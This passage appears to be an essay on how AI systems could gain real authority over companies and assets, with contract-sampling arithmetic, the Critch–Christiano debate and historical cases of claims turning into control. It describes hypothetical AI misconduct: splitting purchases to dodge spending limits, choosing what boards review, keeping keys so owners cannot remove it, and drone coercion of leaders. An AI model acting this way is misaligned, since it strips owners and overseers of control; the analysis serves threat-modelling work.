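An uninformed owner should therefore approve whatever an informed agent proposes, as long as αB is greater than zero. The owner could refuse, but has no reason to. Before the cost of finding out, the owner's expected gain is

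E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

An owner who is certain to know (E = 1) gains B, and one who never knows (E = 0) gains eαB. Being informed is therefore worth B(1 − eα), which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and more likely to want what the owner wants. Suppose a human manager finds the right project 60% of the time (e = 0.6) and wants what the owner wants 80% of the time (α = 0.8). Being informed is then worth 52% of B. If the owner replaces the manager with an AI system that finds the right project 99% of the time and wants what the owner wants 95% of the time, being informed is worth only 6% of B. It is reasonable for the owner to stop keeping informed at that point, because the benefit is about a ninth of what it was.

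The model leaves out losses from unsuitable proposals. If such a proposal costs the owner L, the owner should approve proposals unread only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. For a contract that would bring in $1,000 if it suits the owner and lose $4,000 if it doesn't, α must be above 80%. Reading the contract first is worthwhile only if the reading costs less than (1 − α)L. At an α of 99%, that is $40, or a few minutes of a director's time.

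Aghion and Tirole listed overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day creates both, because its human owners can't review every decision and a rival might act first if they delay.

### Ten thousand contracts a day

Suppose a company's AI system makes 10,000 contracts a day and its board can examine 20. The directors then see only 0.2% of the contracts.

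They can still learn a good deal if they choose the 20 at random and recognise a bad contract when they read one.

| Bad contracts per day | Chance that one day's sample contains one | Chance within 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 18% | 98% |
| 10 | 2% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 4% |

Sampling can reveal a repeated problem but will probably miss a single disastrous contract. Even if the company signs 100 bad contracts a day, the board needs five or six days on average to find the first, and by then the company has signed about 550 bad ones. The odds are worse if the AI system chooses the 20 contracts or writes the summaries that the directors read.

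A spending limit lets the board decide on most of the money while reading few of the contracts. Suppose a company signs 10,000 contracts in a day, worth $50 million in total, and the 20 largest make up 60% of that value. If those 20 need the board's approval, the directors read only 0.2% of the contracts but decide on $30 million. An AI system could get around a limit on single contracts by splitting a $3 million purchase into 30 purchases of $100,000, so the limit has to count everything the company buys from one seller. Some of the most important commitments also require no payment when they are signed. An agreement to buy from only one supplier for ten years may not state a price, so the board would need a separate rule that exclusive or long contracts require its consent.

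How much control a veto restores to the directors depends on what happens when they do nothing. If every contract takes effect after 24 hours unless someone objects, 9,980 contracts a day go through unread. If contracts take effect only with approval, the company can make only the 20 a day that the directors can read, and it loses its customers. The board can also suspend the AI system without knowing about any particular contract, but that also stops the company's business.

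The most promising remedy is a second AI system that reads all 10,000 contracts and passes the 20 most doubtful ones to the board. It helps only to the extent that it catches problems the first one misses. Using the same model for both is therefore risky, as Wang and Saxena's simulated traders all sold on the same fake headline. The second system also gains some real authority, because it chooses which contracts the board examines.

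Human boards have never read most of their companies' contracts either. The directors of a supermarket chain set policies and budgets, and leave the lettuce orders to their thousands of employees. A scheme against the owners would need the cooperation of those employees, any of whom might resign or talk to a journalist. When a single AI system signs everything, one fault can affect every contract at once, and there may be no colleague to notice.

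### How asset managers use AI to vote shares

Most shares in large American companies belong to people who never vote them. Their asset managers vote instead, and for years many of these firms have relied on proxy advisers, companies that study the questions put to shareholders and recommend how to vote. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, said in a speech reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) that many firms made these recommendations their default instructions. The firms can override the default, but Daly remarked that everyone knows how much effort that takes. This gave the advisers influence over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock".

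That is formal authority without real authority, and no AI was involved. The issue is also political, and Daly was speaking partly in support of a December 2025 executive order that accuses the proxy advisers of pushing political agendas. But Daly's test for detecting the problem works whatever one thinks of the advisers' politics. It checks whether a firm's votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to its adviser's standard positions.

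In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers in the United States, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ would help manage the votes, analyse data for more than 3,000 annual meetings and give portfolio managers recommendations. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, made the stronger claim that the firm, which manages more than $7 trillion, would now rely solely on Proxy IQ.

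J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026) describe a much more human process. Committees that include senior investment, legal, compliance and risk officers approve the voting policy every year. Some of its rules fix the vote in advance, but staff can override them if they record why. Executive pay, mergers and contested elections are judged case by case, and a human administrator decides which of these votes go to the portfolio managers. Outside voting services still administer the instructions for every company and cast some votes themselves, for example in certain index funds. The description of the voting process does not mention AI.

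People at JPMorgan kept the formal authority and a procedure for using it, but their real authority depends on what they read. The guidelines let them use outside research on foreign companies, but they review only in-house research on American ones. If Proxy IQ produces most of that research, a portfolio manager who doubts a recommendation has no second opinion to compare it with.

In the same speech, Daly recommended AI agents for this work, on condition that people review the output. People could do that for shareholder votes. Spending an hour on each of 3,000 meetings would take 3,000 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees, which a firm with $7 trillion can afford. If its staff end up approving whatever the software proposes, the cause will be habit or cost-cutting, not the volume of work.

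The larger risk is that many firms use the same system. If three funds each hold 7% of a company and follow the same model's recommendations, that model determines 21% of the votes, although each fund has to disclose only its own 7%. The executive order calls for the SEC to consider when investors who share a proxy adviser should count as one group under the rules for disclosing stakes above 5%. The same question would apply to investors who share an AI model.

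### AI systems on boards and in purchasing

A few companies have given AI systems a place on their boards. In February 2024, International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed a system called Aiden Insight as an observer that can contribute to meetings but not vote. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave its system, SKAI, a vote. The human directors can outvote it, and the state remains the fund's only shareholder.

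An AI system that observes board meetings without a vote may still settle most decisions before the meeting starts if it prepares the figures for all of them. Having a vote matters less than it seems, because a system with one vote among many can lose every time. Delaware requires directors to be human, but that does not prevent an AI observer from gaining this influence.

Companies have delegated more in purchasing, where the sums are smaller. Since 2021, Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate discounts and payment terms with some of its smaller suppliers. In the first trial, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached. Walmart's staff chose the suppliers and decided beforehand what the chatbot could concede. When OpenAI let ChatGPT place orders with online shops in September 2025, consumers kept more control because they had to confirm each purchase.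 A retailer with thousands of suppliers would gain little from an agent that needed approval for every deal.

### Critch and Christiano on why boards would stop checking

None of these companies has let an AI system run the whole business unsupervised. In the comments on Critch's post, he and Christiano argued about whether competition would push companies that far and whether shareholders would lose anything if it did.

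In Critch's account, a company appoints an automated chief executive, which at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that skip them close deals first, so the board tells the system to check in less often. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the rest would stop. But they don't manage to agree to stop together, and antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky.

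*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same process without an automated chief executive. In its account, companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, so they give in. AI systems first write emails, later supervise departments and finally run supply chains too complicated for anyone to follow. No one intends to surrender authority, but each step saves time or money. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much speed a company loses by keeping people involved.

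Christiano granted that competition would lead companies to automate, trade quickly and produce as efficiently as they could. But a company whose AI system is loyal to its shareholders can do all of that too, and differs from the companies in Critch's story only in what it does with the proceeds. Christiano therefore argued that competition doesn't explain why the money stops reaching a company's owners.

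One possible explanation is that looking after humans is expensive, so companies that do it lose to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too weak. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one owner saves 95%, the owner's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by only about a third. Critch agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but expected ruthless companies to gain an early advantage because others who want influence would copy them or invest in them. He also expected these companies to cooperate well with one another, since they share the same simple goal. Christiano asked for an example of such cooperation and could not think of one himself. He argued that an American manufacturer that shares its methods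 with Chinese rivals does worse than one that sells them. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but two companies loyal to humans could make the same agreement.

Christiano also asked why an automated chief executive that was on the shareholders' side wouldn't meet with the board and explain where things were heading. In Critch's version, the board has already given up the meetings, but Christiano didn't think this excused the system. He considered a system misaligned if it takes its owners' resources and doesn't return them when asked, or if it behaves well only when someone checks on it every day. He saw such failures as a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

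Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as all-or-nothing, when it is a matter of degree. Even a number very close to 1 shrinks toward zero when multiplied by itself enough times, and 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. If each of the company's 10,000 daily contracts has a 99.99% chance of serving the owners, the company makes one bad contract a day on average and gets through a whole day without one only 37% of the time.

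The multiplication is alarming only if a single bad contract can ruin the company or if the bad ones all push in the same direction. If the harms are small and random, the owners lose a tiny fraction of their profits and should be happy with the system. Christiano accepted talk of degrees of alignment, but replied that the systems in Critch's story are not 99.99% aligned, because they know they could do far better for their owners and don't care.

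Christiano is more convincing about money, because competition doesn't force a loyal system to keep the profits, but Critch is more convincing about attention. A board that examines 20 contracts a day cannot distinguish a loyal system from a nearly loyal one, and a board that takes the time to find out puts its company at a competitive disadvantage. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the size of this disadvantage depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can correct the system in a couple of days, boards can keep doing it, and a company that stops has made an avoidable mistake. If a correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, few companies will bother, but then the system was badly misaligned in the first place.

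### Whether shareholders want what their companies do

Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear. The researcher Eric Drexler replied that he doubted companies have this goal today. They try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same thing. A company can become more valuable by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by making customers dependent on it and then exploiting them, even though some of them own its shares. Someone who holds shares in two competitors loses if one gains a little by destroying the other.

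This explains how an AI system could do exactly what a board asks and still harm the owners. It also makes intervention less likely, because directors rarely dismiss a chief executive while the share price is rising. But it does not explain a loss of control, because shareholders who notice that they are breathing poison can still elect other directors.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had raised the most basic objection to Critch's stories. Their disasters happen because AI systems fail their own users, which is the ordinary alignment problem, so having many systems instead of one adds little. Kosoy saw some merit in the idea that cooperative AI systems could help companies escape the race by agreeing to stay loyal to their owners. But if people already had loyal AI systems, they could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. (Carl Shulman added that loyal advisers would also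 warn governments, which have the power to stop companies.)

Gradual disempowerment is the idea, from Kulveit and others, that humans could lose influence step by step. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* supposes that everyone has a personal AI representative that is fully on their side. This would help somewhat, but states and corporations pursue goals too. The paper illustrates this by assigning 60% of the agency in the world to individuals and 20% each to corporations and states. If corporations also get better AI, a shareholder with a loyal AI adviser may face a company whose AI systems are loyal to the company. The adviser could at least tell the shareholder which voting rules or contracts would weaken the owners' position. Whether that is enough depends on how many owners act on the advice, since someone with 50 shares cannot change a board alone.

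### What delegation requires

An AI system can gain real authority over a company without any change in the law and without any money of its own. The directors are still human and still sign whatever needs their signature. The shareholders still receive the profits, which may even rise.

An AI system that runs a company for its owners keeps control only as long as the board continues to delegate it, whereas a buyer of shares keeps control until it sells them. To build a factory that takes three years, the system has to keep the directors satisfied throughout, or commit the company so firmly in the first months that cancelling would cost more than finishing. Slow production therefore helps the owners in this case, because it gives them time to see what they are paying for.

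Boards would also need some reason to trust the system, and by the same sampling arithmetic they could get one quickly. If 300 randomly chosen contracts in a row are good, the directors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. At 20 contracts a day, that takes three weeks, well within Critch's five months. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 bad contracts a day. To be equally confident that there is less than one a day, they would have to read 30,000 contracts without finding a bad one, which would take six years at the same pace. Even then, they would know only how the system behaves while they are reading its contracts.

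## How ownership on paper becomes control of physical things

An AI system that runs a company can decide to raise a tenant's rent or shut a power station, but somebody or something else has to collect the money or stop the turbine. The same is true of an AI-run fund that has just bought the company. Five links normally connect a claim to its physical effect:

1. A register lists the new owner.
2. The owner appoints a manager.
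3. Workers or machines do what the manager orders.
4. Suppliers deliver what the work requires.
5. Courts and police deal with anyone who refuses.

Suppose an AI-run fund with one compliant human director buys a landlord company for $6 billion. The company has no debts and owns 20,000 American houses worth $300,000 each. It rents out each house for $2,000 a month and employs 400 people, most of them in repairs.

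### Who could refuse the new owner

The firm that keeps the company's share register could refuse to record the sale if the papers were defective or a court had forbidden it. If the shares were tokens on a blockchain, no clerk would record the sale, but a court could still order the company to ignore the token holder's votes.

The old chief executive could also refuse to give up control. In June 2020, the board of Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of the chip designer Arm, voted to dismiss its head, Allen Wu. Wu still held the official seal, which Chinese companies use to sign contracts and register changes, and stayed in charge until April 2022. In an automated company, passwords and private keys serve the same purpose as the seal. If an AI system runs the landlord company and holds the keys to its accounts, owners who vote to replace the system may likewise be unable to remove it.

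The 400 employees could strike or resign. Few would do so over a change of shareholder, but some might refuse to switch off a family's heating in January. Software that controls the heating would switch it off on command. But the command must come from someone with the right credentials, who is not always the owner or the person standing next to the machine. In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where it was useless because someone had locked it remotely. Automation would therefore take the power to refuse away from the 400 employees and give much of it to the few firms that supply the machines, the software updates and the computing.

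The landlord company also needs electricity, boilers, insurance and a bank. Today, a human manager at any of these suppliers could refuse to deal with an AI-run owner, though most would accept one that paid its bills. An automated supplier might check only the payment. In Critch's production web, hardly any suppliers still have a human who could refuse.

In most American states, the company cannot simply change the locks on a tenant who neither pays rent nor moves out. It has to get a court order, and a sheriff's deputy or similar officer then carries out the eviction. Until then, the tenant keeps possession of the house even though the company owns it.

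### The state behind the claim

Everyone who owns things at a distance relies on officers like this deputy. Lawyers can turn almost any asset into capital, as the law professor Katharina Pistor argues in *The Code of Capital*, but the resulting fortunes last only because a state will enforce the lawyers' work. ProMarket's *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality* lists the six areas of law they use. Property and collateral law determine whose claim comes first. Corporate and trust law protect a pool of assets from its owners' personal creditors. Bankruptcy law ranks creditors when a debtor cannot pay everyone, and lawyers can use contracts to imitate the other five.

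Pistor (2022) argues in *Legal coding beyond capital?* that access to the state's force is also decentralised. Private parties can often create a new kind of claim without first asking a legislature or court, and call on the courts later if someone violates it. An AI-run fund would need no guards, because deputies would enforce its claims on the same terms as any other landlord's. Nobody would check beforehand whether its purchases were good for the public. It could also choose a favourable legal system, since many countries enforce legal choices made elsewhere. But Pistor points out that no global state stands behind global finance. The fund's claim to a house in Ohio therefore depends on the willingness of Ohio officials to enforce it.

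Most people pay their rent out of habit, or because they want a good reference, and never see a deputy. The system depends on this. *Capital's global rule* claims only that markets among strangers "depend on the possibility of coercion", which a state can maintain with very few officers as long as few people refuse at once. Suppose the local deputies can carry out 20 evictions a day. They would need a week if 100 of the company's tenants stopped paying, and about four years if all 20,000 did.

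Automation could reduce the fund's dependence on deputies. American car lenders already install devices that keep a car from starting after the borrower misses a payment. Where the law allowed it, a landlord could use electronic locks the same way. But a tenant can still break a lock, and the police who respond have to decide whom to help.

### What the fund can do on the first day

The fund's decisions would take effect at very different speeds, even if nobody refused anything.

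| Decision | Earliest effect | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop repairs and cancel orders for supplies | The same day | Leases and housing codes, which tenants can enforce in court |
| Turn away new tenants | The same day | Lost rent, and laws against discrimination |
| Pay the company's spare cash to the fund | Within days | The company must remain able to pay its debts |
| Pledge the houses for a loan | The same day if a lender has agreed beforehand, otherwise weeks | The lender's valuation |
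| Raise rents | As each lease ends | Tenants who move out, and rent control in some places |
| Replace repair staff with robots | When a manufacturer can deliver suitable ones | Existing robots and factories |
| Build more houses | Most of a year | Land, permits, materials and crews |

Even raising rents takes time. If the leases last a year and their end dates are evenly spread, about 1,670 come up for renewal each month. A $200 increase in monthly rent then adds $333,000 in the first month and reaches $4 million a month only after a year.

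Pledging the houses as collateral is much more powerful. At 60% of their value, they secure a loan of $3.6 billion, which buys another 12,000 houses. The fund can pledge those too, and so on. If lenders and sellers keep agreeing, it ends up with 50,000 houses worth $15 billion and debts of $9 billion, although no one has built a new house. A 40% fall in house prices would then wipe out everything the fund put in. But until something goes wrong, it decides who may live in two and a half times as many homes as it could buy with its own money.

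The owner of a power station can do harm faster than a landlord can. Operators can shut down a gas turbine within minutes, but a replacement takes years to build, so a fund that bought several plants in a region with little spare capacity could cause a shortage on its first day. Officials can overrule such a decision. In May 2025, the US energy secretary ordered the owner of the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep it running, about a week before its planned closure. The owner complied, and its staff kept operating the plant. If a plant had no staff and its control system didn't carry out the order, officials would have to send engineers, and perhaps police to get them inside.

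### Egypt, 1875 to 1882

Egypt shows how far financial claims can go when governments with navies support them. Its ruler, the khedive, formally governed the country for the Ottoman sultan. The Egyptian state took its first foreign loan, of £3.3 million, in 1862. It borrowed more to fund modernisation and repay old debts, and by 1876 it owed £91 million. As security, it had pledged customs duties, railway income, the salt tax and nearly all its other general revenues, and the khedive had pledged his family's estates.

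In November 1875, Khedive Ismail needed cash and sold his shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government. The canal had taken ten years to dig. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Suez Canal Purchase and the making of modern Britain*, the sale took ten days from when the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, heard that Ismail was looking for money, and it gave Britain 44% of the company. Britain paid £3,976,582 for 176,602 shares, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Supply—The Suez Canal Shares*). Parliament was not sitting, so the Rothschild bank advanced the money for a commission of 2.5%. Ismail had already signed away the dividends for years to come, so Egypt promised to pay Britain 5% a year on the purchase price, about £199,000.

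The purchase did not give Britain control of Egypt, or even a majority stake in the company. When the House of Commons debated it in February 1876, the chancellor of the exchequer, Stafford Northcote, responded to the objection that in a war Britain would have to use force to keep the canal open, whether or not it owned shares. He said he was thinking of peacetime, when Britain might want to send troops to India without a foreign party closing the route.

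Egypt suspended payments on its treasury bonds in April 1876. In May, it set up the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a debt office under commissioners whom the creditors' governments nominated. Local officials sent the taxes of several provinces to this office instead of the treasury. In November, a British and a French controller began supervising the state's income and accounts. By 1877, more than 60% of Egypt's revenue went to the debt, according to Country Studies, a history from the US Library of Congress. Within about a year of the default, foreigners had gained control of most of the state's revenue, though Egyptian officials still collected it.

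Egyptians then began to resist. Foreign creditors won many cases against the government in the mixed courts, which heard disputes between foreigners and Egyptians, but the government generally didn't pay. In 1879, army officers occupied the finance ministry after a cabinet that included Europeans put 2,500 officers on half pay. That April, Ismail's new government dismissed the European ministers. Britain and France responded by pressing the sultan to depose Ismail. The sultan did so in June, in a telegram addressed to "the ex-khedive". Under Ismail's son, a law of 1880 limited the government to half of its own revenue.

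By early 1882, Colonel Ahmad Urabi, who led a movement against foreign control, was minister of war. In July, the British fleet bombarded Alexandria. An army of 20,000 landed in August and defeated Urabi at Tall al-Kabir on 13 September, and British troops stayed in Egypt for more than seventy years.

The case supports the view that claims can redirect existing wealth long before anyone builds anything new. It also shows that claims stop working once enough people refuse to honour them. The creditors' court judgments were worth little against a government that would not pay, and from 1879 they depended on diplomatic pressure and finally on soldiers.

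Debt was one of several reasons for the invasion. Britain also wanted to protect the route to India, and riots in Alexandria had killed both Europeans and Egyptians. The Ottoman Empire also defaulted, in 1875, and accepted a similar debt administration in 1881, but did not become a colony. Egypt's creditors came from rival countries, and the international debt office gave each country a reason to stop the others from taking over, so the office may have delayed British rule more than it helped bring it about.

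The comparison with AI-run entities fails when it comes to military force. The bondholders did not command the fleet, but they could appeal to a government that did and had its own reasons to act. An AI-run fund holding American government bonds would be trying to collect from the same state whose courts and soldiers it would need. It would have a better chance of collecting from a small country. If the fund were registered in the United States and had American investors, the US government might press its claims, perhaps without knowing or caring that an AI system made the decisions.

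### Russia, 1995 to 2007

Russia's loans-for-shares scheme transferred large companies to new owners while the economy was still shrinking after the end of the Soviet Union. In late 1995, the government borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and gave them shares in 12 state companies as collateral. It did not repay the loans by September 1996, so the lenders could then auction the shares, and they usually sold them to themselves.

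The first auction, for 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, took place in the Siberian town of Surgut. The local airport closed that day, which kept other bidders away, and the company's own pension fund won (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*).

The scheme was smaller than its reputation suggests. Treisman estimates that the shares made up 8% to 10% of the Russian stock market's value and that the companies' combined revenue was less than 9% of GDP. Even a generous estimate puts the holdings of the businessman Boris Berezovsky and six other bankers at about 15% of GDP, though Berezovsky claimed in 1996 that the seven of them controlled half the economy.

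Managers were the most effective opponents of the sales. The original plan covered 43 companies, but managers got most of them removed. Managers also gained the most from the sales. Those at the oil companies Surgutneftegaz and LUKoil got shares in their own firms for about $542 million less than the market price, while the three best-known outside buyers together got a discount of about $185 million. So the people who already ran a company were often in the best position to become its owners. If a board put an AI system in charge of a company's money, the system might have the same advantage, since it could use that money to buy the company's shares for an entity it controlled.

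Owning shares did not give the outsiders control of the oil. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank acquired 45% of Yukos for $159 million. At the time, Yukos's main production company, Yuganskneftegaz, was selling its output through a network of Chechen gangsters, who possessed the oil without legally owning it. The new owners had to force out entrenched managers and organised crime, and most of these owners survived assassination attempts. They also spent about three years squeezing out smaller shareholders, often by issuing new shares to dilute their stakes.

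The physical benefits of the change of ownership came four to eight years after the auctions. Yukos's investment in its oil fields fell to $92 million in 1999, then rose to more than $1.1 billion in the first ten months of 2003. Between those years, output rose by 62% at the oil companies that had gone to outside buyers, compared with 15% at three state-owned ones. Treisman concludes that the new owners ran their companies well once they had secured them, which critics of the scheme had not expected.

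The state then took Yukos back. From July 2003, it arrested Khodorkovsky and other executives, demanded billions of dollars in back taxes and froze the company's assets. It forced the sale of Yuganskneftegaz on 19 December 2004. Yukos was bankrupt by August 2006 and was struck off the company register in November 2007, as IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* recounts. Its assets went to the state-owned companies Rosneft and Gazprom. Most of this took the legal form of tax collection, but an international tribunal ruled in 2014 that it was an expropriation and that the Russian courts had "bent to the will of Russian executive authorities". The tribunal awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, after deducting a quarter for their own abuse of tax rules.

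On 17 October 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal against the award, which AP (2025) reported as a definitive end to the case. With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion. According to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), the shareholders' two tangible successes have been selling trademarks, including vodka brands, for €1.6 million and seizing a plot of land in London. The trademark sale covers less than 0.003% of the debt. The shareholders' claim is about as strong as courts can make it, but almost everything Russia owns is in places where Russia controls the police.

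Yukos's owners had spent several years defeating managers and gangsters, but the state took their main oil fields in only 17 months. This suggests that a government can quickly recover physical assets from very rich owners if it wants to. The Russian state wanted to because Khodorkovsky was becoming a political rival and the oil was valuable, whereas governments in Critch's story have little wish to act.

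The Russian state could also imprison Khodorkovsky. A state could not do that to an AI system, although it could arrest the human director who signs for the system and seize the computers it runs on. Yukos did not operate the tax office's software or the army's communications. A state that had handed such systems to an AI-run company might find that company much harder to raid than an oil firm.

### Where Critch's story leaves paper behind

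Through day 150 of the flash economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, people could take away anything the DAOs have by refusing to honour their claim to it. Human companies supply the DAOs' computers, and the DAOs' contracts have value only as long as their partners keep them. The same is true of the controlling shares that the real estate DAO buys. If a government declared those shares void, the DAO would have no way to collect the rent, even though the houses and the people in them would still be there.

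In Critch's scenario, the first step beyond ownership on paper is the construction of "large and well-defended facilities", which starts within six months. Mines and data centres already have fences and guards, and the United States has more private security guards than police officers. But human guards generally let in a police officer with a warrant. A facility is beyond the law's reach only when its defences also work against the state, and Critch doesn't explain how the DAOs' facilities get to that point.

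In the same months, the DAOs place orders for machines to run mines and other industrial sites. These machines would replace the workers, and later many of the suppliers, who could refuse to cooperate. Slow construction delays this step more than any other. Until the machines are in place across mining, power, transport and chip manufacturing, the DAOs depend on millions of people who can stop work.

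People can also come to depend on the companies, and this dependence may protect the companies as effectively as walls would. In one of Critch's slow stories, some citizens ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive". Such dependence can develop around existing power stations and food warehouses, without any new buildings.

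At the beginning of year two, the DAOs send drones to visit heads of state. The DAOs are now using force themselves instead of asking anyone to enforce a claim, so the legal chain from register to sheriff does not explain how they gain this power. Production lags offer less protection here than elsewhere, because drones are small and cheap, and Ukraine alone made more than a million of them in 2024. The DAOs would still have to obtain armed drones from manufacturers who need government licences, get them past the defences of nuclear powers, and survive the response of any leader who was not intimidated.

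Private companies have commanded armies before. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company had around 200,000 soldiers and paid them from taxes it collected in India. Most were Indians with grievances of their own, and many mutinied in 1857. The British government put down the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown. An AI-run entity with armed drones would have no soldiers who could mutiny. Its weak point would be that someone else might be able to lock the drones remotely, as someone did with the farm machines from Melitopol.

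## When humans can undo a transfer

When an AI-run fund buys a landlord company, it becomes the owner through an entry in a register, and whoever keeps the register can change the entry back. Changing it requires no construction, so humans could in principle undo the purchase as quickly as the fund made it. In practice, reversals have taken from a few hours to several years.

| Transfer | Sum | Who undid it | Time taken |
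|---|---|---|---|
| Share trades in the crash of 6 May 2010 | More than 20,000 trades | The American exchanges | Hours |
| Nickel trades on the London Metal Exchange, 8 March 2022 | About $12 billion | The exchange's chief executive | Twelve hours at most |
| Theft from The DAO, 17 June 2016 | About $60 million | Most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers | 33 days |
| Digital dollars linked to a fraud ring, 2023 | About $225 million | The issuer, Tether, which froze them | Months of investigation, then almost no time |
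| A Chinese company's purchase of the dating app Grindr, from 2016 | About $245 million | American officials, who made the buyer sell | More than four years |

### Exchanges that cancel trades

According to the SEC, as the markets closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges agreed on a common rule and cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that many other trades at very low prices stood. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold at $17 did not.

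The London Metal Exchange (LME) reversed much larger trades in 2022. Nickel for delivery in three months opened at just under $30,000 a tonne on 7 March and passed $100,000 early the next morning. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15. At the new prices, members would have owed its clearing house, which stands between every buyer and seller, another $19.75 billion in security at short notice, according to the appeal judgment by Males (2024) in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange*. The exchange feared that several members would default. At 12:05, the exchange's chief executive cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. The market stayed shut until 16 March, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange in Elliott*.

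The cancellation protected traders who had lost money at the expense of those who had gained. The hedge fund Elliott had sold nickel at the high prices and said it lost about $456 million in profits. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street together sued for $472 million. In November 2023, the High Court ruled that the exchange could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances without consulting the traders beforehand, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Elliott lost its appeal, and the Supreme Court refused to hear another in January 2025, according to LME's *Judicial review*. The exchange had reversed the trades in a morning, and they stayed cancelled during the almost three years it took to settle whether the reversal was lawful.

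The exchange could act this fast because all the trades were a few hours old and no nickel had moved. Elliott had also accepted the exchange's rules, which allow the exchange to cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate". If an AI-run fund bought a real estate company, the contract would rarely give a government a similar right to cancel the purchase.

### The Ethereum fork

Ethereum had no such rule in 2016, when an attacker robbed The DAO, an early crowdfunded investment fund. The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer had publicly warned about the fund three weeks earlier. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares its flaw to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the balance, so a customer can withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker took 5% of all ether, Ethereum's currency, and another 10% was at risk.

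The attacker could not spend the stolen ether immediately. On the day of the theft, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that The DAO's rules would lock it for about 27 days, and he proposed a software update to freeze it for longer. Eleven days later, Lange (2016) disclosed in *Security Alert* that the update also had a flaw, which would have let attackers clog the network with computation they didn't pay for.

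The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that splits the network if some computers refuse to adopt it. This one would move the ether to a contract from which The DAO's investors could collect it. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, explained that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, so a community vote would set the default in one of the main programs. Each operator could still choose the other option. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that about 85% of the miners, who added new entries to the record, followed the fork on 20 July. The fork moved about 12 million ether, including some that friendly hackers had taken to keep it safe. The other miners kept the old record, in which the theft was never reversed. Its currency, Ethereum Classic, is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum.

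The fork came about six days after the 27 days ended. It still worked because The DAO required further waiting periods and votes before anyone could take money out. Sirer had disliked these rules before the theft because investors could not easily withdraw their money, but the same rules kept the thief from withdrawing the stolen money before the fork.

A similar rescue would be harder today. When North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion of ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for another fork. Ethereum's developers rejected the idea because the thieves were already moving the ether through many accounts, and undoing those transfers would have undone honest people's transactions too.

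### Freezes and forced sales

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep its value steady, usually at one dollar. The issuers of the two largest, Tether and Circle, can freeze the coins in any wallet, even though only the holder has the private key. Tether can also destroy frozen coins and issue new ones to the victims. The Bybit thieves avoided this by holding ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer. Less than two weeks after the theft, Bybit's chief executive reported that exchanges and other firms had frozen only 3% of the money. In Critch's story, much would depend on whether CoinMart had kept the power to freeze GasCoin.

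A government can also force a buyer to sell what it has bought. The Chinese company Kunlun bought a majority of Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018. American officials worried about users' private data and told Kunlun in 2019 to sell the company. Kunlun completed the sale in June 2020 for about $600 million, more than twice what it had paid. A forced sale would take control of a company away from an AI-run fund, but the fund would have the money to buy another one.

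### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pools many people's deposits, so outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

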